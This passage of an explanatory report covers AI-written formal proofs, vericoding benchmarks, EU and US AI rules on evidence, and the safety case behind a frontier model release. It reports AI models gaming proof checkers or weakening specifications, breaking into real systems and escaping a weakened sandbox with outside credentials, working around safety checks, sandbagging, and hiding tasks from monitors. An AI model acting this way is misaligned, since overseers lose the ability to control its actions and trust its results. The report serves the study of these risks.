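Other teams have started filling these gaps. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux program compiled for x86, the type of processor in most desktop computers and servers. x86 instructions are harder to model than RISC-V ones, but far more programs depend on them. Like Anthropic, Zellic and V12 work on the compiled program instead of the source code, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate the result. The same processor model also works for programs written in any language.

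In November, Google DeepMind applied the same approach to Signal, the encrypted messaging system. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs of four properties of the unmodified machine code of Signal's reference library. One is forward secrecy, which means roughly that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. Proving these properties establishes much more about the software than proving that it doesn't crash, and cryptographers had spent years defining them. According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, the proofs don't cover group chats, the phone apps, key generation or side channels (leaks through things like timing). An attacker who takes over the phone can read the messages without violating any of the proved properties.

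Human effort has also fallen in smaller projects. Theorem translated 1,276 statements from a textbook on program verification from one proof language into another in about two person-days, against an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. Category's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that every transaction a blockchain accepts can pay its fees, which took four person-weeks in July 2025 and would now take less than one. Both comparisons set real work against an estimate by people selling or promoting the method, so the exact ratios deserve some caution, but there is little doubt that the effort has fallen.

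Demand for formal verification has risen along with supply. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) points to a large increase in web searches for it over two years and attributes the increase mainly to AI coding. Engineers understand less of the code that AI agents write, so they need another reason to trust it. The same agents also make verification easier. And once writing code is fast, checking it is where companies can still save time.

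Some of this demand is for finding bugs rather than for guarantees. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents copy functions from the main implementation of Python into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. By November the agents had finished 16% of the program. Trying to prove something about a function means dealing with every odd case, and the work produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. Developers benefit from those reports even if nobody completes the proof.

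### Trusting a proof without trusting its author

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the length of the Anthropic proofs at 180 million lines, and *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion. Even the lower figure is about 750,000 lines per entry point, nearly four times the length of the whole seL4 proof. People won't read proofs this long and don't need to.

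Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, which, like Lean, is a proof assistant. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones by one of a short list of rules, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. The kernel does not search for a proof, so it can be far simpler than whatever found one. Its check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and however many wrong guesses came first. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof scripts one of the best uses of language models because the checker rejects any nonsense the model invents and the model has to try again.

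Auditors are in a much better position with a Rocq or Lean proof than with the output of most neural network verifiers, which report "proved" without giving them anything to check. They can rerun the kernel on their own machine, and then have to examine only the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the result to mean anything: the kernel, the specification, and the model of the processor and operating system.

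In the Signal project, 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor model. A reviewer who checked 100 lines an hour would need 260 hours, or between six and seven working weeks, for the trusted part and more than 30 years for the proofs.

The proof checker can also have bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) demonstrates one in Lean, which displayed a very short, invalid proof of this true theorem as correct. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. An AI agent under pressure to get a proof accepted might find and use such a bug without being asked. Axiom, which sells AI-written proofs, guards against cheating with the Lean comparator, a separate tool that checks that the agent has proved the agreed theorem and has not altered it. Once the developers fix a bug in the checker, an auditor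 can run the old proofs through the new version to see which still pass.

Proofs that take little effort to write also make verified code easier to change. The seL4 team had to structure its proofs carefully so that they would be easy to repair when the program changed. Langley suggests that with enough automation, careful structure may matter much less, because only the existence of a proof matters and an AI can write another. Very complicated proofs can still exhaust the checker's memory.

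### Proving the wrong thing

A company that wants a verified program for sorting lists of numbers might specify that the output must always be in ascending order, but forget to require that it contain the same numbers as the input. An AI could then supply a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so the program meets the specification, and the kernel correctly accepts a proof of a line or two.

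The mistake can also be in the assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, take an example from a benchmark called FaithformBench. Its authors gave an AI a deliberately false piece of algebra to translate into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, since

3ˣ⁺² = 9 · 3ˣ = 9 · 5 = 45.

The AI's translation declared x to be a natural number. The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and none of them is 5. This makes the assumption 3ˣ = 5 impossible, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, including 51. A single symbol had made a false statement provable. A software specification can fail in the same way, for instance if it covers only inputs that meet two incompatible conditions.

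These errors are common when AI writes the specification. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an agent wrote graduate-level Lean statements that compiled 89.5% of the time but matched the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time. In another, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. Rewarding a prover only for producing an accepted proof also gives it an incentive to weaken the statement.

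A good specification is of little use if the proof is about the wrong program. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database, it returned essentially the textbook description of the algorithm Etcd is based on. This passed every check but had little to do with the actual code. Across frontier models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real program. Andrews and Zhang try to prevent this by testing each Lean copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before anyone proves anything about it. That is sensible, but it means the link between proof and program depends on sampling. Proving things about the compiled program directly avoids the copying step, though the model of the processor still has to be right.

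*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes the bugs that remained after one such proof. The proved application code had no memory errors in 105 million test runs. The two bugs found were both outside what the proofs covered, and one was in the runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. For an auditor, this result supports trusting the proof, but it also shows that a program labelled "verified" can still have bugs outside what was proved.

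Much of the remaining human work is checking the trusted base. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that writing definitions and theorem statements was harder than writing proofs. The team spent most of its time revising Claude's definitions until a person could read them. A simple way to test a specification is to try it on programs that are obviously wrong, such as one that always returns an empty list. If such a program passes, the specification needs work.

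Reputation used to offer some protection against trivial proofs. Keles recalls that people assumed seL4's developers had not proved something trivial, because verification work was held to a high standard and a researcher's reputation depended on it. Other experts also reviewed such work and built on it. An AI can now produce a million lines about a trivial property in an afternoon. Keles wants people to say which properties of which program they have verified, instead of talking about "formally verified software".

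### Success rates on benchmarks

Benchmarks for verified coding, sometimes called vericoding, test whether a model can write a program from a formal specification and prove that the program meets it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025) reported success rates for off-the-shelf models of 27% in Lean, 44% in Rust (with a verifier called Verus) and 82% in Dafny. Much of the difference comes from the languages. Dafny and Verus pass most of the reasoning to an automatic solver, so the model has to supply only hints and invariants, whereas in Lean it has to write more of the proof itself. On one set of 157 tasks, adding a plain English description lowered GPT-5's success rate in Dafny from 76% to 69%.

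An older test, DafnyBench, removes the hints from finished programs and asks the model to restore enough of them for the verifier to succeed. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best result rose from about 68% in the original study to 89% for the strongest single model in a later one. About 96% of the programs were solved by at least one of the models tested. The task is narrow because the model is given the program and its specification.

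More recent results vary widely. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* reports a gap of 75 to 95% between passing tests and passing proofs for models released up to April 2026. On CLEVER, a set of 161 small Lean problems, Claude has succeeded on 98.1% of those with consistent premises, writing the specification, the program and the proof each time. The results probably differ largely because of how many attempts a model gets and whether it sees the checker's error messages. The 98.1% also leaves out some CLEVER problems that contained contradictions, which shows that even people who write tests for formal specifications make mistakes in them.

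These percentages are a poor guide to what a well-funded team can prove, because a benchmark normally limits the number of attempts, while a company can let its agents run until the checker accepts a proof. A success rate of 27% per attempt is no obstacle if a failed attempt costs little and the checker catches every failure. The same rate would be a serious problem in writing the specification, because no program catches the failures there.

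### Learned weights

The software that runs a language model is ordinary code. It reads billions of weights from a file and performs a fixed series of arithmetic operations on them. An AI could plausibly prove that this code never crashes and that it computes the right function of the weights, up to a stated rounding error. But the proof would hold for any file of weights in the right format, so it would apply equally to a harmless assistant and to a model trained to write malware.

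Proofs about the code surrounding a model are still useful because a small verified component can isolate a large unverified one, as in HACMS. A developer could verify the sandbox that limits which files a model can open, the code that checks its requests to use tools, or a gatekeeper like the one for the water tank. As with the verified firewall that Dalrymple favoured, these proofs can show that the code limits what the model can reach, but not that the model's actions within those limits are harmless.

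An AI can also try to write proofs about a neural network's weights, and a kernel would check them as strictly as proofs about software. Before contributing to the Anthropic project, Rajashree Agrawal and Jason Gross worked on handwritten compact proofs for networks that pick the largest of four numbers, and automation would save real effort there. But a programmer usually has a reason for thinking that a piece of code works, which a proof can follow, while training leaves no such explanation for the weights.

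Much of the cost of verifying neural networks also comes from running the verifier's search, which even a largely AI-written verifier like Vibecheck still has to do. "Never crashes" means the same thing for all 123 libraries, so Anthropic could reuse the libraries' tests as specifications. Developers can't do this with their tests for harmful answers, because they have no exact definition of harm.

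## What AI laws and codes require as evidence

None of the main AI rules in the European Union, California or New York requires a developer to prove mathematically that a system is safe, so making such proofs easier to produce has limited effect. The strictest, an EU code that developers can choose to sign, requires thorough testing by the best available methods. California and New York mostly require developers to publish what they do.

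### What applies in December 2026

The EU's AI Act distinguishes AI systems, which people use for a particular purpose, from general-purpose models like the ones behind chatbots. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if it serves a sensitive purpose such as hiring, credit scoring or policing. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Aircraft follow the aviation rules described earlier.

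The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, enforcement began in August 2026. For models on the market before the duties applied, it begins in August 2027.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

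### "As resilient as possible"

The European Commission's *Article 15*, the AI Act's main provision on robustness, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies".

"As possible" sounds stricter than "appropriate", but Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) argue in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that, for robustness, the appropriate level is the highest possible one. Other articles make the requirement less strict. Under Article 8, providers must take account of the system's purpose and "the generally acknowledged state of the art", and under Article 9 they may leave some remaining risk if they judge it acceptable.

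The Act also uses "robustness" differently from the researchers who build verifiers. In Article 15, robustness concerns accidents, such as a faulty sensor or an unexpected input. Deliberate attacks, including adversarial examples (slightly altered inputs that fool a classifier), come under cybersecurity. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the standard for attacks is lower because providers have little control over attackers. They add that nobody can anticipate every attack or guarantee complete protection.

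A proof of local robustness covers every input within the stated distance, whether an accident or an attacker produced it. It could therefore support both claims, but only for that distance and only for the network, whereas Article 15 covers the whole system, including sensors, databases and other software. A provider may also achieve robustness through a backup like the water tank's gatekeeper.

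Article 15 sets a standard for the system but specifies little about the evidence needed to show that the system meets it. Providers must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions and name the metric they used, which they choose themselves. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system, but neither article specifies how to measure them. The clearest statement about evidence is in Article 9, which requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". This wording fits sampling, since a provider could decide in advance to accept a failure rate of up to 1% and then run 300 independent trials without a failure. But the Act does not set the threshold, so another provider could choose 5% and need only 60 trials.

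For some small networks, "as resilient as possible" might eventually require more than this. If a credit-scoring network is no larger than the ACAS Xu networks and its provider can state exactly how much a small change in declared income may alter the score, the provider could use a verifier to find violations quickly and then fix them, and a regulator might reasonably ask why it had not. Even then, the provider would have to fix the network but would not have to present a proof.

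### Who assesses a high-risk system

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the sensitive purposes, including hiring and credit, the provider carries out this check itself. But a provider of biometric systems, such as face recognition, needs an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless it has fully applied the official technical standards.

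Regulated products follow their own sector's procedures. The European Union's Omnibus clarifies that putting a high-risk AI system into a product does not automatically require an outside assessment. If the sector's law lets a manufacturer rely on standards instead, it still can.

If a provider follows a harmonised standard, one that the Commission has requested and published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By late October 2026, European Parliament Research listed only one published harmonised standard, which covers quality management, or how a provider organises its work. Standards for measuring robustness were still in development.

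### Models with systemic risk

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models so capable that their failures or misuse could do large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce systemic risks.

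The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show the AI Office that it complies in another adequate way. Signing does not create a presumption of conformity, and the Commission has not yet requested harmonised standards for these models.

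A signatory may release a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. It sets its own criteria, but these must include measurable capability levels for the four risks every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It then sends the AI Office a report justifying its decision and describing the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is close to a safety case, though the Code does not use the term.

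The evidence behind the report may be much less precise than a proof or even a sampled failure rate. The developer must estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but may do so in words, such as "moderate". The evaluations must meet a higher standard and be reproducible and as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting. A developer can show this by using large enough samples, for example. The testers must also try to bring out the model's full abilities and minimise the risk that it deliberately underperforms.

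The Code mentions quantitative safety guarantees once, in a list of eight kinds of measure developers might use to reduce risk. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal, chaired one of the working groups behind the chapter, so the drafters knew of the idea. The Code comes closest to requiring conclusive evidence in an exemption. According to a recital (an introductory paragraph that explains a text's purpose), developers will often have to use state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can "conclusively" rule out the risk.

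### Twenty business days

Of these rules, only the Code gives a figure for how long an evaluation should take. Evaluators need enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks". This improves on much current practice, since outside evaluators have sometimes had less than a week before a release, or no access at all.

In twenty business days, or about four weeks, one copy of an agent running day and night can complete 84 eight-hour tasks. By the rule of three, 84 independent runs without a failure would put the failure rate below about 3.6%. A thousand copies running in parallel would complete 84,000 tasks, and if none failed, the limit would fall to about one in 28,000. At the illustrative price of ten dollars a task used earlier, those runs would cost $840,000. The strength of the evidence from such a test therefore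 depends far more on the computing budget than on the number of days. The Code requires only "adequate" computing budgets and gives no figure.

Evaluators also need adequate access, including, where appropriate, access to the model's internal values and to a version with the fewest safeguards. These provisions address limited access, one of the obstacles that more computing power cannot remove. However, the developer must protect the model's security and may limit access for that reason.

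Under the Code, developers must normally involve outside evaluators, with two exceptions. The first applies if the developer cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, judged partly by its scores on lightweight benchmarks. Any model on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as a reference if the developer knows it well enough and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. A developer could therefore skip outside evaluation of a new model because it resembles an old one that nobody assessed under the Code. The most capable new models should not qualify for this exception, since they score higher than their predecessors.

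The AI Office checks the developer's report, which must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Suppose a software bug spoiled one run in ten and made the model look less capable than it is. Five random samples would all miss the bug 59% of the time. The Office would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of including a spoiled run. The Code allows the Office to ask for more samples, and it would often be wise to ask.

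### California and New York

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

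California's SB 53 only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). To count as a catastrophe under the law, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. But the law does not state how improbable a catastrophe must be before a developer may release a model, so an auditor cannot work out how many clean trials would be enough.

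Developers must keep the commitments in their frameworks, which gives them a reason to commit to little. A commitment to "appropriate testing" is much harder to breach than a commitment to run three million agent trials. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2% of a large developer's revenue. At ten dollars a trial, the three million trials would cost $30 million, far more than the penalty. Damage to the company's reputation may be a stronger deterrent.

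No state body routinely checks the assessments. Developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and they must report serious incidents. The Attorney General can sue. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the Attorney General would have to rely on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions" to enforce the law. The law protects employees who report violations, and people inside a company are often the only ones who can compare its published summary with what it did.

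New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. Governor Hochul signed the bill after legislative leaders agreed to amend it to be more like California's law. The amended act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which may check developers more regularly than California does.

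| Rule | What the developer must support | Evidence named | Who checks | Time and resources | Allowances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The system is suitably accurate, robust and secure | Tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance; technical documentation | Usually the provider; an outside body for some biometric systems and regulated products | No figure | "Generally acknowledged state of the art"; technical feasibility; acceptable remaining risk; simpler quality management for smaller firms |
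| AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | The developer has assessed and reduced systemic risks | State-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing | AI Office | No figure | State of the art |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin | State-of-the-art evaluations and risk modelling; estimates may be in words | The developer, usually with outside evaluators; AI Office | At least 20 business days for most evaluations; "adequate" computing and staff | Effort in proportion to risk; equally effective alternatives; less detailed reports from smaller firms |
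| SB 53 (in force) | The developer follows its own published framework | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | Attorney General, after the event | None | Revenue threshold; redactions; protection for reasonable statements made in good faith |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | Published framework and incident reports | New state office; Attorney General | None | Revenue threshold |

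### ISO/IEC 24029

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, describes three groups of methods. Formal methods produce proofs, statistical methods use sampling, and empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. In an empirical trial, for example, engineers might watch how well a robot works in a real warehouse.

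Part 2, published in 2023, is a standard on using formal methods. It explains how to choose a property, define the set of inputs and apply a suitable method at different stages of a network's life cycle. The properties it covers include stability, which is close to local robustness, and reachability, which concerns the states a system can get into when a network controls it. The VerticalCAS benchmark described earlier tests a reachability property.

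None of the rules in the table makes Part 2 compulsory. Like other ISO standards, it is voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to it. The Commission could in principle adopt a version as a harmonised standard, but following it would only give providers a presumption of conformity, and others could show compliance in another way. Auditors can already use the series to describe precisely what kind of evidence a provider has. If a provider reports "robustness testing in line with ISO/IEC 24029" without naming the method, the evidence could be a proof or an expert's opinion.

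### Did cost shape these duties?

The clearest evidence that cost mattered is the EU's decision to delay its rules. According to the Omnibus, keeping the original date was not justified because late standards and late national authorities risked "a significant increase in implementation costs". The legislators therefore delayed the duties but left the wording of Article 15 of the AI Act, on robustness, unchanged. Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, dismisses the changes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) as more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only bought itself time.

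Cost is also why smaller firms face lighter requirements. The Omnibus extends simpler quality management to all small and medium-sized providers of high-risk systems, and the Code lets smaller signatories write less detailed reports "to reflect size and capacity constraints".

There is much less evidence that cost determined the level of proof. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment put compliance at about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking that the system complied. At €100 an hour, the second amount would pay for 30 to 75 hours of an expert's time, which might be enough to run an existing verifier on a small network but not to develop a new proof. But the Commission was estimating the cost of rules it had already drafted, and did not compare them with a version that required proofs. Nolte and colleagues note that it also expected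 companies "would anyway have to ensure that their product actually works", so it did not treat accuracy and robustness as much of an extra burden.

The recitals of the European Commission's Code tie the depth of an assessment to the size of the risk and state that the work deserves "significant investment of time and resources". They also describe finding the most effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge", which suggests that the drafters saw lack of knowledge, rather than cost, as the main limit on verification. A developer may use a more efficient method if it is at least as effective, but the Code does not list cost alone as a reason for accepting weaker evidence.

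In California, politics clearly played a part. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed the requirement. In its summary, the committee attributed the removal to "opposition concerns", without specifying whether opponents objected to the cost, the loss of secrecy or outside scrutiny in general. In the same round of changes, the legislature raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. The companies that remained covered could presumably afford an audit, so cost is a weak explanation for dropping the requirement for them.

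California's earlier bill, SB 1047, also included audits, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. His main stated objection was that it singled out models for their size and cost instead of considering how people use them. In New York, Hochul presented the final act as a common benchmark with California, a reason that concerns consistency between states, not the cost of evidence.

The recitals to the AI Act, the Omnibus and the Code don't mention any decision to reject formal proofs as too expensive. The Omnibus's summary of its consultation mentions only a need for clarification and help with compliance. Cost may still have mattered, since legislators rarely discuss options that nobody has seriously proposed, but the claim that the EU weighed proofs against their cost and chose tests is a guess. For general-purpose models, a simpler explanation is that a law could not require a proof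 that a model is harmless, because nobody has a specification of harmlessness for the proof to use.

### The case for flexible wording

Verification methods change faster than laws. If a law had required Reluplex in 2017, developers would have been stuck with a tool that soon became outdated. A duty to use the state of the art changes as the methods do, without legislators having to vote again.

A rule that names a method can also encourage developers to satisfy only the letter of the rule. If a law required every language model to come with a proof of local robustness, a developer could choose a distance so small that the proof covered only the original prompt, as in the GPT-2 certificates described earlier. The proof would be sound, but it would not make the public any safer. An open-ended duty to assess the risk at least lets a regulator object that the evidence is irrelevant.

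Another common argument, that small firms must be able to comply, makes sense for high-risk systems, since a company with ten employees may sell software that ranks job applicants. It is much weaker for frontier models, because once a law has exempted small firms, their limited budgets are no longer a reason to be lenient with large ones. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. California exempts every company with revenue of $500 million or less from its main duties. The state's legislature acknowledged that smaller developers might also come to pose catastrophic risks but left them to future laws, according to its findings in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025).

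### The case against it

A duty based on current practice cannot by itself improve that practice. If every developer tests its models for a week, a developer that does the same can claim to meet the standard. The risk of a weak standard is greatest when a few companies do nearly all the work in a field, because their habits then define what is normal.

The Code partly guards against this. It defines best practice as the methods accepted among providers as the best available, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". A signatory therefore cannot defend a weak evaluation by pointing out that its competitors do the same. The AI Act's standard for high-risk systems, the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, is probably less demanding, because new methods take time to gain general acceptance. A verifier that won last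 year's competition might count as state of the art under the Code before it does under the Act.

Even the Code's definition only requires a developer to use the best existing methods. If the best available evidence about deception comes from staged tests that the model may recognise as tests, those tests will satisfy the duty to evaluate, however little they show. The developer must still include a safety margin for the uncertainty, but it decides the size of that margin.

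The law can be stricter than this. In its 1978 Kalkar decision, on a fast-breeder reactor, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court interpreted a law that required precautions in line with the state of science and technology. The court held that the authorities had to refuse a licence if science showed that a precaution was necessary and engineers could not yet provide it. A similar rule for AI would put the burden of missing knowledge on the developer, which would have a strong reason to pay for better methods. It could also keep useful models off the market for years, or indefinitely if nobody ever writes the specification.

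A less drastic option is for regulators to set the required result and let developers choose the method, as aviation does with its target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. For instance, a legal limit on how often an agent may destroy a user's data would give developers a reason to invest in better sampling, sandboxes or proofs, whichever met the limit at the lowest cost. Regulators would have to choose a number and define the failure precisely, which they could do much sooner for lost data than for deception.

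## What developers claim when they release a frontier model

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a system card, a long document describing a new model, the company's tests of it and its view of the risks. Since the law leaves developers much of the choice of evidence, system cards are the best record of what a large developer considers enough evidence. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two forms in which Anthropic offers the model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and is available only to organisations that apply.

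### The claim

Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour by Mythos 5.2 as low, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). The rating concerns misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic describes the danger as a model with extensive access inside an organisation that tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, making serious harm more likely later. For example, a model might quietly alter the results of safety research.

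This is much narrower than claiming that the model is safe. It leaves out ordinary mistakes, and it is compatible with a good deal of minor misbehaviour, some of which Anthropic found in its own tests.

Anthropic has changed its risk rating once. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's models as "very low, but not fully negligible". For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic called the risk very low but higher than for earlier models. In August it raised the rating from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), because Claude models had accidentally broken into real computer systems in a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests. No test score had predicted these accidents well enough for Anthropic to raise the rating beforehand.

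### How the argument fits together

The August report is in effect a safety case. It covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, and with each later release Anthropic describes what has changed since. The argument divides misalignment into types: known problems, unknown problems that affect the model's behaviour nearly everywhere, and unknown problems that appear only in some situations. In simplified form, the risk from each type is

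chance that the model has the problem × harm if nobody intervenes × chance that nobody intervenes.

Eight claims then give the details. Claim 3, for instance, is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", and Claim 6 is that people are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm even if such misalignment exists. Claim 7 is that the company has considered the important routes to disaster, and it lists eight of them.

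Probabilities stated in words are hard to multiply because readings that all seem fair can give different results. If "very unlikely" means a 1% chance that the model has such a problem, and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that someone stops the harm, the chance that the model has the problem and nobody stops the harm is 1% × 40% = 0.4%. If the words mean 5% and 50%, it is 2.5%, about six times as high.

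Claim 3 shows how a safety case combines weaker evidence to reach a strong conclusion. It has four supports: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, an examination of the training process, and the alignment assessment (tests of how the model behaves). Each support alone makes the problem only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Suppose each would miss a badly misaligned model one time in five. All four would miss it one time in 625 if they fail independently, but still one time in five if they all fail for the same reason. Butler and Finelli raised the same concern about shared failures in software written by separate teams.

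Anthropic's Claim 1 is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Much of the rest depends on this claim, because a model that was good at concealment could defeat several of the supports at once. The evidence for it has become less reassuring. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the model released in September, Anthropic ranked the model among the most capable it had tested at controlling its written reasoning and completing hidden tasks unnoticed. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

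### What the evidence consists of

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, goes through the new system card section by section. The table sorts the main evidence behind the release. The last two rows cover other risks Anthropic assessed, automated AI research and biological weapons.

| Evidence | Kind |
|---|---|
| Scenarios in a weakened sandbox | Sample |
| Automated audit of the model's behaviour in staged situations | Sample |
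| Readings of the model's internal values | Sample, with expert interpretation |
| Tests by the UK AI Security Institute | Sample |
| Pilot use before release | Monitoring in use |
| Similarity to earlier models | Expert judgement |
| List of eight routes to disaster | Expert judgement |
| Outside assessment of the model's research ability | Sample and expert judgement |
| Biology trial with specialists | Small sample, graded by experts |

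None of these items is a proof, since nobody has a specification of misalignment. They also differ in how directly they bear on the claim. Testing a model in a sample of staged situations gives evidence of how it behaves in those situations, but someone has to judge what that implies about a model working inside a company for months.

Monitoring has the advantage of covering real situations. Monitoring of Mythos 5.1 caught the model working around safety checks or exceeding its permissions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, which could still mean almost 100 cases per million. It found no long-running deception, but how reassuring that is depends on how likely the monitors were to catch it.

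*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which a misconfigured test gave Claude internet access. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. That search missed a set of transcripts with internet access, and the company found the fourth case only while gathering material for outside reviewers. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the same four cases and no others of similar severity.

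Finding all four again is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A scan that catches each case with probability s catches all four with probability s⁴, which equals 0.05 when s ≈ 0.47. So even if the four were typical, the result would be compatible at 95% confidence with a scan that misses about half of all cases. The four may well be easier to find than average, since people had already found them.

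### The sandbox figure

Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, which limits what a model can reach, and observed how its models behaved. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

The precision of Mythos 5.2's 3.1% failure rate depends on the number of scenarios. On its own, the rate could mean one failure in 32 scenarios, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6% to 16%, but Opus 5.5's rate of 3.3% makes that unlikely. If both models faced the same number of scenarios, and each scenario counted once, their failure counts must differ by at least one. Allowing for rounding, the two rates differ by less than 0.3 percentage points, so there must have been more than 333 scenarios. The smallest number that reproduces both rates is 359, with 11 failures for Mythos 5.2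 and 12 for Opus 5.5.

| Scenarios | Failures | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 359 | 11 | 1.7% to 5.4% |
| 1,000 | 31 | 2.2% to 4.4% |
| 10,000 | 310 | 2.8% to 3.5% |

These intervals are too narrow if the scenarios are variations on a few dozen basic situations.

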